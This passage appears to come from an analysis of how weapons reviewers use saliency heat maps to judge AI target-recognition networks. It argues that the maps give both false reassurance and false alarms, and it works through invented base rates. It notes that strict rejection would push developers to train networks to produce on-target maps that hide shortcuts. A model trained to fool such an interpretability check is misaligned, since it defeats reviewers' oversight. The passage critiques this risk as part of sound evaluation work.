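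Heat maps can give a weapons reviewer false reassurance in practice. Fraunhofer FHR may have been right to trust the heat maps of its own networks, but a reviewer who accepted such maps without other evidence would be relying on the weakest inference in the invented example.

Maps can also raise false alarms. Clark and colleagues' maps highlighted watermarks even for networks whose performance did not depend on them. If only 10% of networks were faulty and the other invented rates stayed the same, fewer than a third of the networks with off-target maps would have a shortcut, so reviewers who rejected them all would mostly reject sound networks. Rejecting them all would also give developers a reason to train networks to produce on-target maps, which is easier than removing the influence of the ground.

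These objections are strong enough to rule out maps that highlight the target as grounds for approval. They matter much less when a reviewer uses a map only to choose the next test, because a false alarm then leads to little more than another test with the background swapped.
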